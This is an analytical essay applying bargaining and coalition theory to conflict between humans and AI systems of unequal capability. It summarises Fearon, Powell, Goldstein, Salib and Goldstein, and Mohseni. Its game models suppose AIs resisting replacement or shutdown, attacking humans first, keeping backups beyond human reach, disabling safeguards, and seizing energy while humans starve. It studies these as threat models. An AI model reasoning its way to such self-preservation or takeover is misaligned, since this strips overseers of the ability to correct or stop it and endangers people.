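# Bargaining, conflict and coalitions among AI agents of unequal capability

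## The problem and the concepts needed to model it

Bargaining theory studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Economists developed it to explain wage talks and trade. AI safety researchers now apply it to AI systems because they expect that several systems with different goals and very different abilities will have to share hardware, money and electricity with one another and with people. In this literature, an agent is any party that acts as if it pursues goals, whether an AI system, a person, or a group that acts as a unit.

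Suppose a data centre holds 100 units of computing hardware and three agents have plans for it. A strong AI would train its successor. A weaker AI, built by another company, would run protein simulations. The engineers who operate the data centre would rent the machines to hospitals. The three can split the hardware, or they can fight over it, by sabotage or by cutting the power, and lose part of it. Two of them can also join against the third, either the two AIs against the engineers or the engineers and one AI against the other AI.

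### What "unequal" can mean

The strong AI may be "more capable" in several distinct ways. It may have more resources, such as money or machines it already controls. It may have more computational power, which lets it calculate more, remember more or look further ahead before it must act, and so find a deal that its rival misses. Or it may have a wider range of actions, including commitments. A program might rewrite itself so that it can no longer back down, or let another program inspect its code, whereas the engineers can only make promises.

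An agent may have one of these advantages without the others. The engineers may control the power switch and still lose every argument. A simple program that has committed itself to refusing anything below 70 units may do better than a far superior planner that cannot commit itself to anything. A formal model may vary one kind of inequality and hold the others equal. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), on which most of the theory builds, assumes two people who are "highly rational", "equal in bargaining skill" and fully informed of each other's preferences. Its model can represent unequal resources but not unequal computation, which needs different mathematics. Without further argument, we can therefore infer little about fast and slow bargainers from a result about rich and poor ones.

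### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The game of Chicken is a good first example, here with the payoffs used in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). Suppose the two AIs each choose whether to hold back from a contested block of machines or try to seize it. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one tries to seize the block, it gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both try, each loses 10.

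In two equilibria, one AI seizes and the other yields. In a third, each seizes with probability 1/10. Against a rival that does this, an AI loses 0.1 on average whether it seizes or holds back, so neither has a reason to change. But both seize in one play out of a hundred on average. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it can be worse for both agents than mutual restraint, and the definition alone does not determine which of the three they will reach. An AI that could visibly commit itself to seizing would secure the equilibrium that favours it, which is one way a wider range of actions leads to a larger share.

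The players in Chicken cannot make enforceable agreements. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, credit Nash with distinguishing such non-cooperative games from cooperative ones, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. The bargaining and coalition concepts below belong to the cooperative branch. Whether AI agents could enforce their agreements is a separate and important question.

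### Two agents and one surplus

This example leaves out the weaker AI for now. If the strong AI and the engineers fail to agree, the AI gets 20 units and the engineers, who control the building, get 40. These amounts are the disagreement point. The other 40 units go unused until the two sides agree, and they are the surplus, the amount the two gain together by agreeing. Both sides do better than they would without a deal under any division that gives the AI between 20 and 60 units, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

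Nash's solution picks one point in that range. Write u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs from an agreement and d₁ and d₂ for the payoffs from disagreement. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Nash derived this rule from four conditions:

- The units in which we measure each agent's utility make no difference.
- No other agreement is better for both agents.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen anyway leaves the outcome alone.
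- If the situation is symmetric, so is the outcome.

Only the product rule meets all of these conditions. To prove this, we set the disagreement point at zero and rescale both utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the agents could mix it with (1, 1) by lottery and reach a product above 1, contradicting the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. Next, we enlarge the set of agreements to a symmetric set bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, where symmetry and efficiency force the outcome (1, 1). Returning to the original set removes only alternatives that were not chosen, so the outcome is still (1, 1).

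Suppose payoffs in the data centre are linear, so each further unit of hardware is worth as much to its owner as the last. If the AI gets x units, the product is (x − 20)(60 − x), which peaks at x = 40, so the AI takes 40 units and the engineers take 60. Each side gains 20 over its disagreement payoff, and the engineers end up with more only because their disagreement payoff was higher.

The fourth condition, symmetry, assumes equal bargaining skill. Kalai (1977) dropped it in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* and obtained a family of solutions in which each agent's gain is raised to a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. These weights are usually called bargaining power. If the AI has a weight of 3/4 and the engineers have 1/4, the quantity to maximise becomes (x − 20)^(3/4) × (60 − x)^(1/4). Its peak moves to x = 50, so each side now gets 50 units.

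In general, with linear payoffs, an agent receives its disagreement point plus its weight times the surplus. An even split is therefore poor evidence that the two sides are equals. A split of 50 units each can come from a strong bargainer with a weak fallback, as here, or from two agents alike in both respects, and an experimenter who sees only the final division cannot tell which. The rule also implies that a strong bargainer gains more by weakening the other side's fallback than by improving its own. With a weight of 3/4, the AI gains a quarter of a unit for each unit it adds to its own fallback, and three quarters for each unit it removes from the engineers' fallback. Both sides therefore have reason to try to change the disagreement point, and *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

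It is less clear what the weights represent. They may summarise patience, skill, or who gets to speak last, and the modeller usually sets them by hand. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), two bargainers each choose how tough to be, and toughness always brings some risk that talks collapse. Identical bargainers split the surplus evenly, but if one is more averse to risk, that one gets less. Differences in risk aversion are therefore one possible source of unequal shares, though they have no obvious connection with planning ability.

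The product rule is not the only candidate. Critics have objected to the condition about unchosen options for decades, and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose the AI's software can use at most 45 units. Under Nash's rule with equal weights, the AI still gets 40. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses different axioms to derive a solution in which each agent's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained. Without the cap, this rule also gives the AI 40 and the engineers 60. With the cap, the AI's largest possible gain is 25 units and the engineers' is still 40, so the AI's share falls to about 35. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family of solutions that connects the two, with weights determined by the bargaining problem itself. The choice of rule matters most when agents differ in what they can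 do with the thing they are dividing, which seems likely to be the normal case for AI systems.

### Three agents and their coalitions

Researchers agree less on method once the weaker AI is included again. Nash's axioms extend to any number of parties, but as Rasmusen notes, no non-cooperative model of bargaining among more than two has become standard. Coalition theory mostly leaves out the bargaining process and starts from a value function, v, which gives the total that the members of each possible coalition can secure together.

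Suppose the machines run only on the strong AI's scheduling software, and that either the weaker AI or the engineers can supply the passwords. Then v is 100 for any coalition that includes the strong AI and at least one of the other two, and 0 for every other coalition.

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Here the only such division gives the strong AI all 100 units. If the engineers got even one unit, the two AIs would share 99, but they could get 100 by themselves. By the same argument, the weaker AI gets nothing. *Coalitional games*, a set of lecture notes, analyzes a game of the same form and objects to this answer because the player who takes everything can get nothing alone.

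The Shapley value is an alternative that pays each agent the average of what it adds to a coalition, over all orders in which the agents could arrive. For n agents, agent i receives the sum, over every coalition S that includes it, of

(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where |S| is the number of members. Three agents can arrive in six orders. The strong AI adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first and 100 in the other four, so its value is about 66.7. The weaker AI adds 100 only when it arrives second, straight after the strong AI. That is one order in six, or 16.7 units, and the engineers get the same.

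If the weaker AI and the engineers can now run 10 units without the strong AI, the Shapley value barely changes, to 63.3 for the strong AI and 18.3 for each of the others, but the core becomes empty. By the earlier argument, the weaker AI and the engineers would still get nothing, so they would rather leave and take their 10. Every division of the 100 units therefore leaves some coalition better off leaving. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, interprets an empty core as a sign of strong instability. On that interpretation, a small improvement in what the weaker parties can do together makes every agreement fragile.

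Serrano treats the core as a prediction and the Shapley value mainly as a standard of fairness. But he also describes a bargaining procedure, from the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, that leads to the Shapley value. One agent, drawn at random, makes a proposal. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer has to leave with nothing and the group loses the proposer's contribution. When agents' strategies ignore the history of play, their expected payoffs in equilibrium are exactly the Shapley values. However, the procedure gives every agent the same chance to propose, which a dominant AI might not accept.

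Coalition games also show that power can be only loosely connected to resources. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament of 100 seats decides by simple majority. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have one seat each. The party with 5 seats has the same Shapley value as each party with 46, because any two of these three parties can form a majority and the single-seat parties never affect the outcome.

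The value function v leaves out much that matters for conflict. Serrano's version assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from getting its value, so it does not fit a strong AI that could sabotage the other two. It also leaves out the power to withhold cooperation. With the original numbers, the weaker AI and the engineers can produce nothing together, and they get nothing in the core. If they bind themselves to deal with the strong AI only as a pair, the game becomes a bargain between two sides that each have a disagreement point of zero, and with equal weights the pair gets 50 units. The pair's gain comes entirely from this commitment, which v does not represent.

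### Where the tools came from

Nash worked out his bargaining solution as an undergraduate, for a course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed. His published example has Bill and Jack trading a ball, a bat, a pen and a knife. Kuhn and colleagues report that within fourteen months of starting graduate study at Princeton in 1948, he had the equilibrium concept and a proof that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), a paper for the RAND Corporation, then derived a solution for cooperative games in two ways, from axioms and from an explicit model of the negotiation. Harsanyi dates the main effect of modelling the negotiation to the 1970s, when theorists turned from cooperative solutions to the moves negotiators make to reach them.

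Computer scientists were applying game theory to negotiating programs by 1985, and did so more in the 1990s. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), built on Nash's bargaining problem to design negotiation rules for machines whose owners want different things. They thought game theory fitted computers better than people, because a program really does enter a negotiation with a complete strategy. They set aside the computation needed to find a deal and held that a good protocol should not require any agent to play a special role, so they did not focus on inequality between agents. Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems, gave inequality more attention. Clifton drew on the bargaining model of war, in which rational sides fight although both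 would do better to settle, and argued that AI may change how well agents can commit themselves, modify themselves and model one another. He added that the losses from failed bargains may grow massively with the agents' capabilities. He was cautious about applying game theory to AI, because a system that emerged from evolutionary training, or one with people in the loop, may rely on a mix of heuristics that no utility function captures easily.

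## Theory: when bargaining between humans and AIs breaks down into conflict

In the bargaining model of war that Clifton drew on, war destroys things that both sides want, so two sides that can foresee its result should prefer to agree on that result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked what could stop rational leaders from finding such a deal. His answers are now a common starting point for predicting whether humans and AIs with conflicting goals would fight. In these models, capability mostly means the chance of winning.

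### War as the disagreement point

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. A's expected payoff from war is therefore 60 − 10 = 50, and B's is 40 − 10 = 30. These are the disagreement payoffs, and the surplus is the 20 units that fighting would waste. A prefers any peaceful split that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that gives it more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

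The bargaining range is as wide as the two costs added together. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 80 and 100, but it is still 20 units wide. In this model, unequal power changes how much each side gets but does not by itself cause war.

The bargaining range can vanish if the two sides disagree about their odds of winning. Suppose A believes its chance is 80% and B believes its own is 60%. A now wants at least 70 units and B wants at least 50, but there are only 100 to divide. Their estimates add up to 140%, and the excess of 40 points is larger than the 20 units they would lose by fighting. With a smaller error, they could still agree. If B put its chance at 35%, for example, it would settle for 25 units. Talking may not correct these errors, since each side gets a better deal if it looks strong and neither can simply trust what the other says about its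 strength.

War can also break out between sides that agree on the odds. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explained how fully informed sides can still fight when power is about to shift between them. Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 units today and another 100 tomorrow. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.7, but the AI will improve by tomorrow, reducing the humans' chance to 0.1. Each side loses 10 units by fighting. The winner of a war today takes all 200 units.

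Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to humans, while peace is worth at most 120. Today, the most the AI can concede is the whole 100. Tomorrow, the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war and will not accept less, so humans can get at most 20 of tomorrow's 100. Humans attack because they expect more from fighting than from any peace the AI would accept.

Both sides lose by fighting today. The AI expects only 50 from a war now, so it would accept a deal that gave humans 140 and itself 60. But keeping that deal would mean settling for 60 tomorrow, when it could hold out for 80. Humans have no reason to believe it would do so unless they could read a program that binds its later conduct. If the humans' chance tomorrow were 0.3 instead of 0.1, peace could be worth up to 140 to them and the problem would disappear. A large and sudden shift in power causes the war, so an AI that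 was already strong and stayed that way would not create this problem.

### Why Goldstein expects the usual case for peace to fail

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason about what others will do, and have goals that conflict with ours. In his version of the model, war destroys a share d of the prize, so a side with probability p of winning expects p(1 − d) from fighting. With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed, each side expects 0.4, and any split between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war. (The paper prints the upper limit of A's share as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's payoff from war. The limit should be 1 minus that amount.)

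Goldstein accepts that most conflicts end without violence because violence is wasteful. But the bargaining model predicts peace only if the two sides agree about their chances of winning and can trust each other to keep a deal. He thinks humans and AIs could easily meet neither condition, even if both act rationally.

His first concern is that the two sides would lack the information to judge who would win a war. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning from its score on a multiple-choice benchmark. Human rivals have often fought each other before with familiar weapons, but nobody has fought a war against AIs, and some weapons that kill people may not damage machines. AIs also behave unpredictably in settings unlike the ones developers tested them in, and researchers know little about how a trained network will pursue its goals.

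Uncertainty alone does not eliminate the bargaining range, though. If neither side has any idea who would win, and both therefore put the odds at even, they can split the prize evenly. Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may analyse the same data differently. Both have an incentive to bluff, and bluffs may work better when there is little evidence to check them against. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but an obedient tool, and so put their own chance of victory at 1. This last reason seems the most persuasive, because it explains why humans would be too optimistic. Different methods of analysis could just as easily make both sides too pessimistic, which would widen the range.

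The amount of disagreement needed to rule out a deal also depends on how destructive the war would be. With costs of 10 each, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to more than 120% before the bargaining range vanishes, and with costs of 40 each, to more than 180%. A potentially catastrophic war therefore makes a deal easier to find, provided that the AI would suffer too, which it might not if it had backup copies out of human reach.

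Goldstein's second concern is Powell's problem. He expects AI capabilities to keep growing with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and possibly faster once AIs improve AIs. Jumps matter because rational sides may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, a point he takes from later work by Fearon. One of his historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to prevent a shift in power.

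A bargain can itself shift power. If humans obtain a working off-switch, they become more likely to win any later conflict, so agreeing to the switch also weakens the AI's future position. Humans face the same problem if the AI obtains a right to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power to a limited extent. But a limited shift may be harmless. In the two-period example, humans could accept a fall in their chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3, but not to 0.1. Goldstein's own proposal to cap improvements in AI capabilities makes most sense if some shifts are small enough to bargain over.

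The third concern is how far a war would escalate once it had begun. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides limit the war and one in which neither does. A side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

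The economist Thomas Schelling argued that human enemies solve this problem with focal points, which are conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to notice and respect, such as a shoreline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits work best when they apply to both sides, so that each can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for us to spare in exchange for their sparing ours, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they treated you, requires a way to match the AI's actions with ours.

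This is a good reason to expect that a war with AIs would be hard to contain, but a weaker reason to expect one to start. If both sides foresee total war, they also expect it to do them more harm, which widens the range of deals they both prefer to fighting.

Goldstein's remedies follow from his diagnosis. Governments could measure AI capabilities better, slow their growth, and create points of similarity, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. He also suggests political rights, since democracies rarely fight one another. A territory would give the two sides a border to respect, but it might also help AIs to organise, which he looks for ways to make harder elsewhere in his proposals.

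### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a simpler game to ask what the law could do. They start from the fact that an AI is legally its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law allows this. An AI that foresees being replaced has reason to resist, and if it resists, governments will probably help the company. Each side therefore has a reason to permanently disable the other first.

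In the game, each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack may be a shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are as follows, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI ignores humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by leaving it alone. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the AI faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual attack is the only equilibrium even though both sides would get three times as much if neither attacked.

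Only the order of the payoffs in the table matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a side gains more from a one-sided attack than from peace, and that a side under attack does better by attacking too. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce other games. If mutual attack left each side with −1,000, for example, an AI under attack would do better to give in and take 0, and the game would be Chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. The table shows what follows from their assumptions but is not evidence that they are true. It also includes no move for offering a split, so it assumes that the two sides cannot make a binding deal, which Fearon and Powell set out to explain.

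Threats of punishment would do little to deter an AI that already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose this right limits how badly humans can exploit an AI, so that exploitation gives humans 3,500 and an obedient AI 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 from fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 from leaving the AI alone.

But this peace is fragile. If a successful attack on a passive opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have at most 3,999 to share with an AI that obeys. The AI wants more than 1,000 of this, which leaves humans with less than 3,000. They would then rather leave the AI alone, and it attacks. And since whatever the right gives the AI comes from humans, they will always be tempted to revoke the right.

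### How trade is supposed to change the game

Salib and Goldstein's central proposal is to make humans safer by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. It also does not rely on a contract not to fight, which no court could enforce because the winner of the war might have destroyed the courts. But courts could enforce small trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing power to use as it likes.

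Without contracts, even a small trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by taking what the other delivers and giving nothing back, so nobody trades and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court penalizes cheating, both deliver and each gets 3. Property rights stop the AI's owner from confiscating what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from dictating terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

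A payoff of 3 looks tiny next to 5,000, but a war ends the relationship, whereas trade can go on. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. The game then becomes this one:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

If one side is going to trade, the other now does best by trading too. Salib and Goldstein correctly conclude that the rights overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by trading. The rights turn the game into a stag hunt, so peace still requires each side to believe that the other will choose it.

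If we treat the game as a single choice between attacking at once and trading indefinitely, we can calculate how confident a side must be that the other will trade before it should trade too. When a future of trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. When trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough, but when it is worth only 5,001, the side needs to be about 99.9% sure. Trade therefore has to be worth far more than conquest before a side can safely choose it.

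The calculation also leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write in a note that discounting would in general just mean that more trades are necessary. That is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, perhaps because there is a 0.1% chance that the relationship ends in between. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 needed to match conquest. Trade can beat conquest here only if the discount per trade is below 0.06%. The discount might be that small if trades are very frequent, but an AI that expected humans to revoke its rights at the next election might discount future trades more heavily.

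Power shifts raise the same doubt. An AI that buys computing power may become stronger with every trade, and once humans expect it to become strong enough, they face Powell's problem again. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private, because each could upset the balance. They think the worry that AIs would use contracts to gain power is less serious than it looks.

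The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general mechanism, but neither involves a trading partner whose abilities might double within a year, and the proposal would have to work with such a partner.

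### Far stronger AIs

Both works leave out AIs that are much weaker or much stronger than humans. Salib and Goldstein consider only "moderate-power" systems, a wide band around human level, because people can reliably control weaker systems and stronger ones could reliably overpower humanity. Goldstein says that strategic models do not apply to people who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows.

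In Fearon's model, a far stronger AI would gain little by negotiating. Suppose it would win a war for the 100 units with probability 0.99 and lose only 0.1 units by fighting. It then expects 98.9 units from war, so even if humans surrendered everything without a fight, it would gain only another 1.1. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, and humans may be desperate for one, but the AI has no reason to negotiate if reaching a deal and making sure that humans keep their word would use up more than 1.1 units.

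Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs could remain in the moderate band for longer than their abilities suggest, because even an AI that is better than humans at everything may benefit from human labour. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it values more.

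Whether this works depends on what the AI lacks. Humans do not need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Even when the AI lacks chips, this may not work for long, because an AI that controlled enough land and energy could build more chip factories. The lawyer's example shows only that trade is better than doing without the accountant, not that it is better than taking what the accountant owns, which is the comparison that matters here.

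Humans could instead try to make victory less valuable to AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources AIs value if they took over. In Fearon's model, this would raise the AI's cost of war and give it more to gain from a deal. But this works only if the AI can't disable the system first, which is hard to guarantee when the AI is assumed to be stronger. Even a peaceful deal might not leave humans better off than they were before AI.

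### More than two players and more than two moves

A second objection is that neither humanity nor AI will act as a single player. Salib and Goldstein answer that theorists routinely model whole states as single players. They add that many copies of one AI with identical goals may actually behave as one decision-maker if they can coordinate, and that the first such AI might discourage investment in others. Goldstein thinks the structure of the game matters more than who is playing it, and applies his analysis to a single AI, a swarm of copies, or a government of different AIs.

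The simplification seems more dangerous on the human side. As Salib and Goldstein observe, a company that shuts down an AI keeps the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls mostly on other people. Suppose a shutdown is worth 100 to the company but carries a 20% chance of retaliation that would do 1,000 of harm to humanity, including 50 to the company. Humanity as a whole expects to lose 100 from the shutdown and would leave the AI alone, but the company expects to gain 90 and goes ahead. A model with one human player would leave out this conflict, as well as the possibility that an AI could strike a deal with some humans against others.

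The objection to one-shot choices applies more strongly to the original game than to the version with contracts, where trade can continue as long as nobody attacks. But even the original game can produce peace if humans and the AI already depend on each other, for example because the AI runs supply chains and people maintain its machines. Destroying the other side then destroys part of what the winner wanted, so a one-sided attack is worth 2,500 instead of 5,000. Mutual peace is still worth 3,000, so peace is now the best reply to peace. This makes the game a stag hunt even without new legal rights, although peace is only worth choosing if each side is at least two-thirds sure that the other will not attack.

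Dependence can sustain peace only if each side depends on the other. Suppose humans still need the AI, but the AI now has robots to maintain its machines, so a one-sided attack is worth 4,000 to it and 2,500 to humans. The AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. Humans would prefer peace, but they can predict the AI's attack, so they attack too. Mutual attack is again the only equilibrium, even though only the AI would gain by breaking the peace. If AIs depend on people less as they improve, a peace based on mutual need may therefore be temporary.

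Giving each side more moves can also help. Suppose each side can first spend 200 on safeguards, such as manual controls for humans and protected backups for the AI. If both do, peace is worth 2,800 to each. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 2,000 and the opponent keeps 900, while mutual attack gives each 800. Peace is now the better choice whatever the other side does, because it gives 2,800 instead of 2,000 against a peaceful opponent and 900 instead of 800 against an attacker. This reverses the original assumption that attackers have the advantage, but it holds only if both sides have working safeguards. If only humans had them, they could attack a peaceful, unprotected AI and get 4,800, so the AI would have good reason to distrust them.

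## Theory: what a weaker party keeps when agreement is reached

The weaker side can avoid war and still get a bad deal. In bargaining theory, each side is guaranteed only its disagreement payoff, which can be lower than what it had before the two sides met. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave his windows alone prefers paying to refusing, but he would be better off if the gang did not exist.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a model around this difference to test the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. He takes the word "mutualism" from biology, where it means a relationship that benefits both partners. He calls each side's situation without the other its no-interaction baseline. Mohseni compares a peaceful deal with the world before AI, whereas Goldstein and Salib compared peace with war.

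### The parts of the model

The two sides divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. More resources always help, but each addition helps less than the last. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their baseline, b_H, is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s. If s is 5, humans reach 0.63 with a share of only 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. This share, x_h, is what humans need to be as well off as before.

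The AI has its own goal, which could be anything that uses resources. If humans get a share x of the resources, the AI's output towards that goal is κ(1 − x) when x is at least x̄, and θκ(1 − x) when x is smaller. Here κ is the AI's capability, measured as output per unit of resources, and x̄ is the share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that would survive without this human support, ranging from 0 if the AI can produce nothing without people to 1 if it does not need them at all.

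The AI may also care about humans. If G(x) is its goal output, its payoff is

u_A(x) = (1 − α)G(x) + αu_H(x),

where α is its alignment, the weight it puts on the human payoff.

If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, leaving them with (1 − δ)b_H. They might lose it in a fight, or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI's disagreement payoff is what it would get with all the resources and no human help, minus the damage humans can do. This damage is γκ, where γ is the damage as a fraction of the AI's full output.

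The two sides divide the resources by Nash's product rule, with a weight of p for the AI and 1 − p for humans. The AI's output jumps when humans receive x̄, which breaks a condition that Nash's axioms require, so Mohseni adopts the rule as a modelling choice. He also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, bargains harder, stands to lose less from conflict and can harm humans more. He argues for these assumptions but does not derive them.

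### What an AI that does not care about humans would pay

Suppose α = 0 and humans cannot damage the AI. Without humans, the AI has all the resources and produces κθ. If it leaves humans enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from the relationship only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ.

Humans gain only if x is above x_h. Some share benefits both sides exactly when x̄ and x_h are both below 1 − θ. Capability cancels out, so an AI a thousand times more capable would give up just as large a share if it still needed humans as much.

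With s = 5, humans need a 0.2 share of all resources. If x̄ is no larger than 0.2, they can get this share through exchange only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.8. At θ = 0.5, the AI would give up as much as half of all resources to keep human help. At θ = 0.9, it would give up at most a tenth, which is half of what humans need.

Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. In one example, an AI depends on people completely (θ = 0), x̄ is 0.05, and humans would lose half their payoff if talks failed. With equal bargaining weights, humans get about 36% of the resources and a payoff of 0.84, well above their payoff before AI. As the AI's weight approaches 1, humans' share falls to about 8% and their payoff to 0.32, half their payoff before AI. The AI would produce nothing without them, but it gives them only enough to make them prefer the deal to a breakdown.

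Humans could therefore lose out long before AI stops needing them. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A share that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but humans and an uncaring AI agreed on such a share in only 37%. Bargaining power accounts for the gap. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

Humans who are not useful to an AI can still keep a share if they are able to damage its output. If they can destroy a fraction γ of that output, the AI will accept human shares up to 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI would then leave humans their 0.2 only if they could destroy more than a fifth of what it produces. A threat to destroy a fixed amount weakens as the AI becomes more capable. Destroying 30 units removes 30% of the output of an AI with a capability of 100, but only 3% for one with a capability of 1,000.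 Mohseni does not count a relationship based on threats alone as mutualism, since the AI would do better if there were no humans.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, exchange offers an uncaring AI nothing, and only alignment can keep humans above their baseline. Leaving humans a share of x_h costs the AI (1 − α)κx_h in goal output, weighted by how much it values its goal, and gives it αb_H through its concern for humans. For this to be worthwhile, α must be greater than

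κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

Larger shares do not relax this condition, because human gains diminish. It is therefore a minimum under any bargaining rule.

An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care more, because it will pick whichever acceptable share it likes best. Humans end up above their baseline only if the AI still wants to give them more when they already have x_h. A little more for humans costs the AI (1 − α)κ per unit at that point and brings it α times the slope of the human payoff, u_H′(x_h). So α must be greater than

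κ / (κ + u_H′(x_h)).

With s = 5, the slope is 5/e, or about 1.84, and the requirements are as follows.

| AI capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargaining rule | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An AI with an alignment of 0.9 and a capability of 10 would choose to leave humans about 30% of the resources. At a capability of 100, it would prefer to leave them nothing, even though human welfare still makes up nine tenths of the weight in its payoff, because it has become so productive at pursuing its own goal that the remaining tenth outweighs the rest.

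This conclusion depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, that as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to humans at their baseline. If the value of the AI's goal did not grow with capability, the last column would stay at 0.35, the figure for κ = 1. In his parameter sweep, about 42% of combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the premise held. Without the premise, no combination required an alignment of 0.9 or more.

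AI could also make resources more useful to people as fast as it makes them more useful to itself. If s rose from 5 to 50 while κ rose from 10 to 100, the requirement in the last column would stay at 0.84. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it can continue, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. That seems right for bare survival, but the share humans need may be too small to matter to an AI with access to far more resources than Earth offers.

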